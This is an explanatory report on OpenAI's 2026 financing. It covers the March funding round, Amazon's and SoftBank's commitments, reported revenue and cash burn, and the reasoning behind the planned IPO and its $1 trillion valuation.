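When OpenAI announced the round, it also said that ARK exchange-traded funds would include OpenAI. These funds are baskets of investments that people can buy and sell like a share, so someone who buys one would get a small, indirect stake in OpenAI. ARK is also listed as an investor in the round, but OpenAI did not say how much ARK invested or whether the money came from those funds.

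OpenAI also expanded its revolving credit facility, which works like the limit on a credit card, from $4 billion to about $4.7 billion. It had not borrowed any of it when the round closed. The eleven banks behind the facility include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the lead underwriters of the planned IPO. This overlap is unsurprising, because banks often lend on modest terms in the hope of winning more profitable work later.

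### Amazon's last $35 billion

Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it wanted, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through the filings. Under the contract, an equity commitment letter that Amazon (2026) disclosed to the SEC, a listing and a technical milestone determined only when OpenAI could force Amazon to buy them. Most news stories described the $35 billion as money that would arrive only if OpenAI listed or reached the milestone.

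The milestone was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon redacted the term's definition. For an IPO, OpenAI had to notify Amazon after submitting its confidential draft. Amazon then had to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public S-1, whichever came later.

OpenAI therefore needed to file publicly to force the payment, but apparently did not need to complete the listing. If it had filed publicly on 8 September, the last date that allowed a September listing, Amazon's money would have been due by the 15th, before the shares went on sale. OpenAI might then have kept the money even if the IPO had collapsed. But Amazon redacted some conditions of the purchase, and one of them may have covered this case.

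The Information reported before the deal was final that the milestone was AGI, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Altman's comment to CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", doesn't rule this out, although GeekWire thought it did. He was talking about deals that end with AGI, like parts of Microsoft's, and this clause would make Amazon pay more. A better reason for doubt is that Amazon said it expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months", so the milestone is probably more ordinary than AGI, unless Amazon was counting on the IPO.

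The commitment ran until the end of 2028. It would end sooner if Amazon and OpenAI terminated a separate collaboration agreement, which neither company has published. If one side broke the equity agreement, the other could ask a court to enforce it.

Amazon paid in full without a listing. It told the SEC on 31 July that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon did not explain why. OpenAI had filed nothing publicly, so the IPO clause cannot have forced the payment unless the companies had changed the terms. Either OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestone or Amazon chose to buy.

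The two separate payments suggest that Amazon chose to buy, since the milestone would have required it to buy everything at once. However, a period of five business days around the end of June could have spanned both quarters. Amazon also had little financial reason to hurry. It seems to have had the right to buy at February's price until the end of 2028, and an investor with such a right can usually wait to see whether the shares go up. The public evidence is consistent both with Amazon buying early to support an important customer and with OpenAI having reached the milestone.

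The payment removed one of OpenAI's reasons to list. When the September plan leaked in May, a public filing could still have brought in at least $21.3 billion from Amazon, and perhaps the whole $35 billion, on top of the IPO proceeds. OpenAI had that money by the end of July anyway, and six weeks later Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

Investors had set conditions for OpenAI before. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to arrange up to $40 billion, but only half of that if OpenAI failed to restructure in time, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December. Anthropic accepted similar terms in April 2026, when Google promised it up to $40 billion, with $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026).

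### Why OpenAI had two valuations

Reports on OpenAI's value after the round give either $730 billion, the pre-money valuation, or $852 billion, the post-money valuation, and many people left out the word "pre-money" when citing the lower figure. A CNBC (2026) host interviewing Altman and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion. Quartz wrote in June that Altman's $1 trillion target for the IPO was nearly $270 billion above the last round. That implies a gain of 37%, but investors who bought in March would gain only about 17% at $1 trillion, because they bought at a valuation of $852 billion.

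Strictly speaking, neither figure was right in April. OpenAI issues the shares as investors pay for them, so if it had received $47 billion, its outstanding shares were worth about $777 billion at the round's price. The total would have reached $852 billion only when the last installments arrived in the fall.

The type of share also affects the valuation. SoftBank's 2025 investment came with a liquidation preference, the right to get its money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closed down. SoftBank and Amazon also bought preferred shares in 2026, and these usually have some such protection. The $852 billion valuation is calculated as if employees' common shares were worth as much as preferred shares, so it is probably somewhat too high. SoftBank's shares convert automatically to common stock at an IPO, so it would lose this protection. That gives an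 investor who bought at a high price a reason to oppose an IPO at a low valuation.

### From $157 billion to $852 billion

OpenAI's valuation grew more than fivefold in 17 months. The amounts below come from SoftBank's announcements and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

| Round | New money | Pre-money | Post-money | Price gain since the previous round |
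|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $150 billion | $157 billion | – |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion | 66% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion | 143% |

Early investors gained less than the rise in OpenAI's valuation, because part of that rise is cash that later investors added. Dividing the new round's pre-money valuation by the previous round's post-money valuation gives the gain on a share. From October 2024 to March 2025 this is 260 ÷ 157, or about 1.66, and from then to March 2026 it is 730 ÷ 300, or about 2.43. Together, these gains turned $100 invested in October 2024 into roughly $400 by March 2026. The true figure is a little different because OpenAI also issued shares to its staff and replaced investors' capped claims with stock.

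Each round was also much larger than the one before. New investors bought about 4% of the company in October 2024 and about 14% in March 2026, at more than five times the valuation. If OpenAI sold another 14% at a $1 trillion valuation, it would raise about $140 billion, more than any IPO has raised.

### SoftBank's borrowed money

SoftBank had an unusually strong interest in a listing because it bought its OpenAI shares largely with borrowed money. By October 2026 it had invested $64.6 billion in the company, and at the March price its stake was worth about $110 billion.

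To pay for the 2026 installments, SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term financing. Five banks, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, provided it on 27 March without collateral, and it was due on 25 March 2027 (SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). Goldman was lending to SoftBank, OpenAI's second-largest outside shareholder, while preparing OpenAI's IPO.

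A September listing would have left SoftBank little or no time to sell shares to repay the loan by its due date of 25 March. A 180-day lock-up would have ended on 24 March if OpenAI had listed on 25 September, and after the due date if it had listed on 30 September. SoftBank might have negotiated an exception or sold some shares in the IPO itself, but selling tens of billions of dollars' worth as soon as the lock-up ended would have pushed the price down.

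A listing would have helped more by making it easier for SoftBank to borrow. In April it asked banks for a $10 billion margin loan, secured on its OpenAI shares. If the shares backing a margin loan fall too far, the lender can demand more collateral or sell them. That is difficult when the shares have no daily price and no ready buyers, and the banks could not agree on what SoftBank's OpenAI shares were worth. SoftBank cut the request to $6 billion in May, then returned to $10 billion in July after promising to repay the loan itself if the shares did not cover it. The loan closed in early August, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*.

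The loan was also expensive. SoftBank first sought terms under which it would pay about 7.9% interest, or nearly $800 million, a year, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank wants to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake*. SoftBank could probably have paid less if it had listed shares to offer as security, and it might not have needed the guarantee.

Still, SoftBank did not need the listing to repay the bridge loan. It had borrowed $30 billion and already repaid some of it by late August, when The Next Web was still warning that $40 billion was due in March 2027. In September SoftBank said it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early (SoftBank's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026)). By then Altman had said there would be no listing that year. According to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), SoftBank made its last payment to OpenAI on 1 October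 with money from bonds it had sold in September, and canceled the rest of the bridge facility.

SoftBank is still in debt, though. It seems to have replaced much of the bridge loan with bonds and the margin loan, which give it more time to repay. It would still benefit from a listing in 2027, but it no longer has a deadline next March that makes one urgent.

### Whether private money was running out

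Friar had argued for listing partly because public markets are larger, but the March round gave little sign that private money was short. In February, people familiar with the talks expected the round to exceed $100 billion (Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round*), and it raised $122 billion.

Three companies that do business with OpenAI supplied about 90% of the money in the March round. The other investors together put in about $12 billion, roughly a seventh of what SpaceX raised from the public in June. The round shows that a few very large companies were willing to invest, but not that ordinary fund managers would have put up $100 billion.

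Those managers may have been willing to invest more than they did. OpenAI wanted about $10 billion from them and got roughly that. In February, the OpenAI Foundation was reportedly considering selling them several billion dollars' worth of its own shares so that OpenAI could issue fewer new ones (The Decoder, *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly*, 2026). It probably would not have considered this if buyers were scarce. It is less clear why OpenAI raised $3 billion from individuals. It may have needed new sources of money or wanted to give more people a stake before an IPO.

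The Decoder also points out that the $110 billion was almost exactly the amount by which OpenAI had just raised its forecast of cash burn. This is probably the best argument for Friar's view, because even a record round covered little more than that increase, so OpenAI would have to raise money again before long.

Private investors came back in the fall at a higher valuation, so private funding had not run out in 2026. But some of them could not easily repeat their March investments. SoftBank needed several loans and bond sales to raise its $30 billion, and the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank's debt to negative.

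### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft sell OpenAI computing power, and SoftBank is its partner in building data centers. Some of the money they invest therefore comes back to them as payments. Critics call this circular financing and worry that it makes demand for AI look stronger than it is.

The worry comes from the accounting. When Amazon buys OpenAI shares, it records them as an asset, so the purchase does not reduce its profit. When OpenAI pays Amazon for cloud services, Amazon records revenue. The same dollars can therefore increase Amazon's sales without appearing as a cost. If OpenAI then runs into trouble, Amazon loses both a customer and the value of its OpenAI shares.

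Amazon's investment is closely tied to its sales to OpenAI. On the day of the deal, OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. It also promised to use enough of Amazon's Trainium AI chips to draw 2 gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear plants. The investment was partly a payment for OpenAI's business, since Amazon's $35 billion commitment would lapse if the collaboration agreement ended.

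A supplier may also accept a higher share price than other investors would, because it expects to earn some of the money back. If so, the $852 billion valuation overstates what OpenAI is worth to an investor that isn't a supplier. SoftBank, which co-led the round, had another reason to accept a high price. The price it agreed to pay also determined the reported value of the OpenAI shares it already owned, and it reports changes in that value as profits or losses every quarter.

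But T. Rowe Price and the other financial firms, which have no chips to sell, invested in the same round. They supplied only about a tenth of the money, though, and may have been reassured by how much Amazon and Nvidia invested. Jassy gave a simpler reason for Amazon's investment, telling CNBC that he expected OpenAI to be one of the "very big winners" (Amazon). He was unlikely to say otherwise, but Amazon stands to lose $50 billion if he is wrong.

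The circular money is also small compared with the suppliers' total sales. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026. If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips within a year, the purchases would make up less than a tenth of Nvidia's sales at that rate. However, other AI companies that buy Nvidia's chips also depend on investors' money.

The amounts are closer for Amazon, whose $50 billion would cover about 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI must get the other $88 billion from its customers or other investors. If customers pay most of it, Amazon will have helped a growing business buy equipment it needed, as suppliers in many industries do. If new investors have to pay it, including those who buy shares on a stock exchange, the critics will have been largely right.

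## Revenue, losses and computing commitments

In May 2026 OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its spending, and the company expected to keep losing money for years. How badly it needed a stock market listing depended on how much cash it would have to raise, and figures for that ranged from under $15 billion a year to $120 billion.

### What outsiders knew in May

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By March 2026 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month. It said its revenue was growing four times faster than revenue at companies such as Alphabet and Meta had at the same stage, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026).

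OpenAI's revenue growth slowed in early 2026. Revenue rose three and a half times in 2025. Annualized revenue was $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, and reached $24 billion by March, a pace at which it would only double in a year.

OpenAI missed its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users and several monthly revenue targets, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*. Friar, the finance chief, warned colleagues that slow revenue growth could limit OpenAI's ability to honor its data center commitments, Quartz reported. She also doubted that OpenAI could meet the reporting standards of a listed company.

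Friar said publicly that OpenAI was "going up a vertical wall of demand" and beating its own plan at the highest level. Enormous demand can still fall short of revenue targets, but it is harder to see how OpenAI could miss those targets while beating its plan, unless she was measuring against a different plan.

### Burn and loss in the first quarter

More figures came out on 16 June, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had sent to its shareholders. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue and burned $3.7 billion in cash, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). Some outlets mistook the cash burn for a loss. Qué!, for example, reported in the headline of *OpenAI reconoce pérdidas de 3.700 millones en Q1 2026* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted losses of $3.7 billion, although its summary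 correctly described the amount as cash burned.

The $3.7 billion is OpenAI's cash burn. Its operating loss was $9.3 billion, according to a fuller account of the same documents in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026).

| Measure, first quarter of 2026 | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | Sales to customers |
| Gross profit | $2.2 billion | Revenue minus the cost of running the models for customers |
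| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | The result after research, sales and staff costs as well |
| Net loss | $21.3 billion | Also includes about $12.4 billion of accounting charges that used no cash |
| Cash burn | $3.7 billion | Cash spent beyond what came in |

The operating loss was $5.6 billion larger than the cash burn. Shares given to employees account for $2.3 billion of the difference. The rest probably includes bills OpenAI had not yet paid and subscriptions customers had paid for in advance.

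OpenAI's cash balance supports this reading. It held about $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of December and a little over $73 billion at the end of March. Investors in the March round had paid in about $37 billion by then, assuming that Nvidia had paid its first installment. Adding $37 billion to $40 billion and subtracting a burn of $3.7 billion gives $73.3 billion. A burn of $9.3 billion would have left less than $68 billion.

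Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss also differ in what they count. TechSpot's $21 billion is the operating loss, the difference between $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of spending. 199IT's *OpenAI 2025年营收130亿美元 净亏390亿美元* (2026) gives a net loss of $39 billion, from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times checked. It attributes about $30 billion of this to the corporate restructuring. That amount and the operating loss add up to more than the net loss, so either the two figures overlap or OpenAI recorded gains elsewhere.

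### How much OpenAI had promised to spend

Articles about the planned IPO described OpenAI's future spending with four different figures, often without saying what they included.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $115 billion | Expected cash burn, after subtracting revenue | About four years, to the end of 2029 |
| $600 billion | Planned spending on chips and data centers, before subtracting revenue | Five years, to 2030 |
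| $665 billion | Purchases promised to cloud providers, as of the end of 2025 | To 2030 |
| $1.15 trillion | Announced deals with seven suppliers of chips and cloud services | About ten years, to 2035 |

In September 2025, OpenAI was forecast to need $115 billion in cash from investors or lenders. That forecast was out of date by June, when OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, a total of $82 billion in two years.

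The $600 billion is what OpenAI meant to spend on computing, regardless of who paid for it. IBTimes UK calls it a commitment, but Quartz's word, "plan", is safer because OpenAI has since changed the number. By July, it expected to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

The $665 billion figure is the best evidence of what OpenAI owed, because OpenAI disclosed it to its shareholders. Most of that amount did not appear on the balance sheet, since a company normally records a debt for cloud services only as it receives them.

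The largest figure comes from the PitchBook analyst note *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), which lists $350 billion for Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $100 billion for Nvidia, $90 billion for AMD and $22.4 billion for CoreWeave. These add up to $1.25 trillion. The $100 billion difference from the $1.15 trillion total matches the February expansion of OpenAI's Amazon contract, so the lower total was probably calculated before that deal.

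The $665 billion and $1.15 trillion figures are compatible. About $610 billion of Rolfes's $1.15 trillion is for cloud services from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, excluding the February expansion. The other $540 billion is for Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which design chips, so a total for cloud providers would leave it out. Smaller cloud providers could account for the remaining $55 billion of the $665 billion.

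The chip deals are also the least certain part of his total. OpenAI and Broadcom announced how much computing capacity they would build but not the price, so the $350 billion is an estimate. The $100 billion for Nvidia equals the amount Nvidia said in September 2025 that it might invest in OpenAI, so it may not be money OpenAI owes.

### How long the March money would last

A company's runway is how long its cash will last, calculated by dividing its cash by the amount it uses in a year. The table applies this to the $122 billion that investors promised in March. The last column leaves out Amazon's $35 billion, which was still conditional in May.

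| Money used per year | $122 billion lasts | $87 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $14.8 billion (the first quarter's burn, times four) | 8.2 years | 5.9 years |
| $28.75 billion ($115 billion over four years) | 4.2 years | 3.0 years |
| $120 billion ($600 billion over five years, with revenue paying for none of it) | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |

OpenAI could wait until 2034 to raise more money or would run out in the spring of 2027, depending on how much it spends. This explains why writers reached opposite conclusions about the listing. 龙 used the first quarter's burn and concluded that OpenAI was under less pressure to hurry its IPO. Quartz based its claim that "the math requires public markets" on the $600 billion.

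Both relied on figures that were poor guides to how much money OpenAI would need to raise. The first quarter's cash burn was too low, since OpenAI was already forecasting that it would spend much faster. The $600 billion for computing was too high, because revenue would cover some of it. OpenAI had $24 billion a year coming in by March and expected far more later.

OpenAI's own June forecasts allow a more realistic estimate of how long its money would last. If it had $122 billion at the end of March and burned another $21 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, it would start 2028 with about $44 billion. At the 2027 rate, that would last until the fall of 2028, or until around the end of February 2028 without Amazon's $35 billion. OpenAI also had about $36 billion of older cash, which would add seven or eight months.

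On these forecasts, OpenAI could pay its bills without a September listing, but it needed to raise much more money by about 2028. It could hardly wait until its cash had nearly run out, because suppliers building data centers want to know that their customer can pay. A listing in 2027 would have been early enough. A good argument for listing sooner was that share prices were high and might not be a year later.

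### The doubters and the reply

Rolfes published his note on 28 April, three weeks before the reports of a September listing. He thought even a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 had become unrealistic and expected one in mid to late 2027. He argued that investors would want several more quarters of results before they believed OpenAI could turn $1.15 trillion of obligations into positive cash flow.

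Rolfes mainly argues that OpenAI must make fixed payments even if its revenue falls short. The Oracle contract alone calls for $60 billion a year from 2027, and he estimated OpenAI's net revenue that year at $53 billion. He therefore saw the missed revenue targets as dangerous, though many young companies miss targets.

Rolfes also treats Altman and Friar's joint denial of a disagreement as evidence that they disagreed, arguing that healthy companies don't need to make such statements. That inference is weak, since executives deny false stories too. The reports about Friar's warnings are better evidence. Rolfes thought Friar was asking the right question.

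He thought waiting also carried a risk, because the first AI company to list would set the standard by which investors judged the others. The full title of his note describes the listing as one that "cannot afford to wait". His advice implies that OpenAI was not ready to list and would be worse off as a result.

OpenAI's bills would be manageable if its revenue grew quickly enough. First-quarter revenue was about three times that of a year earlier, and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 33% to 39%. In July, OpenAI forecast revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun. Revenue of $350 billion would easily cover a bill of $60 billion a year, but OpenAI would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years to reach it, and very few companies have done that from such a high starting point.

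OpenAI's defenders can also argue that the commitments are more flexible than they look. Rolfes says they "do not flex downward", but outsiders can't check because the contracts are not public. One sign of flexibility is that OpenAI planned in the spring to spend $600 billion by 2030, less than the $665 billion it had promised to cloud providers alone over the same period. Either it expected to delay some purchases or it calculated the two figures differently.

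The suppliers also have reasons to be flexible. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in OpenAI, which would lose value if they forced it into default. Oracle has less reason to be flexible, but it would struggle to find another customer willing to pay $60 billion a year. A supplier would probably want something in return for a delay, such as a higher price, and may not be able to wait long if it has borrowed to build the data centers. OpenAI can probably delay some of its commitments, but it would be unwise to count on delaying most of them.

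A third reply is that the losses come from investment in future growth. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter, including the cost of training new models. Without that spending, the operating loss would have been about $700 million. On this view, OpenAI's business nearly covers its other costs, and the company chooses to invest heavily in research and development.

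OpenAI needs much of its research spending just to keep its existing revenue, because customers can move to a competitor's better model within months. That makes the spending less like investment in a factory, which keeps producing for decades. The computing capacity OpenAI contracts for stays useful longer, because it can use the same data centers to train models or serve customers.

Since April, OpenAI has moved its planned listing to 2027, which supports Rolfes's view on the date. His comparison with Anthropic has held up less well. He said Anthropic had only about a twelfth of OpenAI's obligations, but by late September Anthropic's draft prospectus showed $518 billion of them, as Mills (2026) noted in *Scoop*. Competing in this industry may simply require huge commitments.

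### The third quarter

Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. OpenAI gave investors the third-quarter figure on a call on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said growth had accelerated since the launch of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively. Business customers now brought in more than half of its revenue.

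OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, mainly the shares OpenAI gives to employees. The excluded costs came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which brings the full operating loss to $13.5 billion.

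| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue | Operating loss including stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | About $7.0 billion (estimate) | $1.23 | $9.3 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 | Not reported |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 | $13.5 billion |

OpenAI's loss in the third quarter was $1.09 per dollar of revenue. News stories compared this with $1.50 in the second quarter, which was unusually bad. The loss was only 14 cents lower than in the first quarter, for which the adjusted loss is an estimate made by subtracting stock pay from the operating loss.

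OpenAI's costs, again excluding stock pay, rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. OpenAI can keep reducing its loss per dollar of revenue in this way for a long time without getting closer to a profit. Some of the extra spending presumably went to research or new capacity that will only produce returns later.

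### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. Other outlets reported the same. Nine days later the figure turned out to be about $50 billion, and AI shares fell.

The two figures differ because they count sales through partners differently, not because OpenAI lost customers. When a business pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the AI company can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. Anthropic uses this method, called gross counting. With net counting, the AI company records only the part it receives. OpenAI counts certain partner sales this way, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the service and is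 responsible for delivering it.

Investors wanted a revenue figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI reasonably gave them one calculated by Anthropic's method, $70 billion a year. Reporters then presented it as OpenAI's ordinary annualized revenue, but the quarterly results show that it could not have been. At that rate, September's revenue alone would have been $5.8 billion. The whole quarter brought in $10 billion, so July and August would have averaged only about $2.1 billion, less than an average month in the second quarter. An annualized figure of $50 billion would mean $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August, which fits a growing company.

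It is less clear how OpenAI's partner sales could account for a $20 billion gap. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to Reuters. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, partner sales would have to be $125 billion to produce the gap, far more than the $70 billion total. OpenAI must therefore record much less than 84 cents of each dollar customers pay through partners. Reuters writes that OpenAI leaves out these sales completely, while Mills says OpenAI counts its share of some of them. A prospectus would have to explain the policy.

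The choice does not affect profit. If a cloud provider keeps $16 of a $100 sale, the AI company has $84 left either way. But it matters to investors who value companies at a multiple of revenue. OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion was about 12 times $70 billion and 17 times $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion likewise includes money that went to its cloud partners.

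Deutscher also makes a smaller mistake in describing the $50 billion as a 77% increase over a year. That would put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $28 billion in September 2025, but it was only $20 billion at the start of 2026. The 77% is more likely growth since the end of June, when OpenAI was taking in about $2.3 billion a month.

### A flat fall and a higher burn

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after its strong summer. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below the company's target. That puts the target at a little over $60 billion. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of the model GPT-6.2, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending.

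OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Even if that is true, the third quarter ended before the flat months began. But two months is a short time, and a better model could restart growth, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done in June.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of almost $14 billion for each of the other three. An investor who relied on the eight-year runway in June would have been badly misled.

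Over two years, though, the forecast has hardly changed. In June OpenAI expected to burn $82 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, and now it expects $85 billion. It has either brought spending forward from 2027 or become more hopeful about that year. The July presentation put the burn from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, a forecast Reuters could not immediately verify (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*). If that forecast still holds, OpenAI will burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year.

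Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion. The $35 billion for 2026 is realistic, because OpenAI had earned $22.4 billion by the end of September and a flat fourth quarter would add about $12.5 billion. Reaching $105 billion in 2027 is much harder, because revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month from November's level and end the year at roughly $175 billion annualized. OpenAI grew faster than that over the summer, but has not yet done so for a whole year at this size.

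OpenAI has time to recover from a bad year. A source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, presumably in cash and securities. If it burned $40 billion a year, this would last a little over three years. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027, OpenAI would miss its forecast by $55 billion. Its costs would also be lower because it would serve fewer customers, so at the first quarter's gross margin the burn would rise to about $61 billion a year, and the money would last about two years. But if OpenAI had to pay for the computing capacity whether it used it or not, as Rolfes fears, the burn could reach $95 billion and the money would last about 16 months.

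## The $1 trillion price and the record of large listings

OpenAI expected to lose money for years, so nobody could base a $1 trillion price on its profits. Reuters reported the figure in October 2025, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and neither the company nor its banks have published any reasoning for it. The target was still $1 trillion in June 2026, although revenue had grown considerably, so it was probably a round number to aim for rather than the result of a calculation. It also had to be comfortably above $852 billion, the valuation at which investors bought in March, to satisfy them. At $1 trillion they would gain 17%, which would have taken six months with a September listing but equals about 11% a year if it takes eighteen months.

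### How underwriters price a company without profits

The usual starting point is revenue. Underwriters multiply it by the ratio of value to revenue at which similar listed companies trade:

value = revenue × multiple, or V = R × m

If similar companies trade at 20 times revenue, a company with $25 billion in revenue is worth about $500 billion. Deciding which companies are similar is the hard part. No American company that mainly develops large AI models was listed in May 2026, so OpenAI's banks had to compare it largely with chipmakers, software firms and giants such as Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

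Faster growth justifies a higher multiple of revenue, so a rough way to compare companies is to divide each one's multiple by its annual growth rate in percent. Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?* (2026) does this for Databricks, a private data software company growing at 65% a year, and gets 0.38, against 0.69 for its listed competitor Snowflake. The same calculation for OpenAI in March gives 0.36, because its price was 36 times revenue and its revenue was on course to grow 100% in a year. OpenAI therefore looks about as cheap as Databricks, but this measure ignores cash flow, and Databricks brings in more cash than it spends.

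The second method, discounted cash flow, adds up the cash a company will produce in future and reduces each amount according to how long investors must wait for it:

V = F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … + Fₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

F is free cash flow, the cash left each year after running costs and investment. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors demand. T is the company's value at the end of the forecast, usually calculated as Fₙ × (1 + g)/(r − g), where g is a slow, steady growth rate from then on. OpenAI's free cash flow is negative for the first few years, so nearly all of its value comes from T, the hardest part to forecast.

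Underwriters then subtract a discount to attract buyers:

offer price = expected market price × (1 − discount)

With a discount of 10%, a $1 trillion IPO needs investors who value the company at about $1.11 trillion. The company bears the cost of the discount, which economists call money left on the table and calculate as the first day's price gain multiplied by the number of shares sold. Visa holds the record on the University of Florida's list, *money left on the table in IPOs*. It sold 406 million shares at $44 in 2008 and they closed the first day at $56.50, so Visa missed out on about $5 billion. OpenAI talked in 2025 of raising $60 billion, and a first-day gain of 10% on that amount would have cost it $6 billion.

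### OpenAI's multiples

| Price | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion, March 2026 | $24 billion, annualized in March | 36 |
| $1 trillion target | $24 billion, annualized in March | 42 |
| $1 trillion target | About $21 billion, actual sales in the year to June | 47 |
| $1.25 trillion, November 2026 | $50 billion, annualized in the fall | 25 |

Published ratios for listed companies normally use sales over the past twelve months, so 47 is the fairest figure to compare with them. It is an estimate based on sales of almost $9 billion in the second half of 2025 and $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) cites a report that puts sales in the first half of 2025 at $4.3 billion, and the second-half figure is the rest of that year's total.

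OpenAI's March price was 65 times its 2025 sales, and in April the only S&P 500 company with a higher ratio was the software maker Palantir, at 75, according to index.vn's *SpaceX and OpenAI IPOs in 2026 could be the largest*. Nvidia, which is extremely profitable, traded at 24 times sales in May, and Snowflake traded at about 20 times its annualized revenue in the spring. Newly listed technology companies usually have much lower ratios than OpenAI. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, puts the median at 11.8 times sales in 2025. Even at the height of the dot-com bubble, the median was well below OpenAI's ratio, at 26.5 in 1999 and 31.7 in 2000.

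In July, Rolfes calculated the annualized revenue OpenAI would need for a $1 trillion valuation. It would need $29 billion at 34.1 times revenue, which he took as its private multiple. It would need $49 billion at Anthropic's private multiple of 20.5, and $67 billion at 15, his figure for a mature company. He thought OpenAI could reach $49 billion within 12 to 18 months under its own plan. OpenAI reached that level by the end of September, less than three months after his note.

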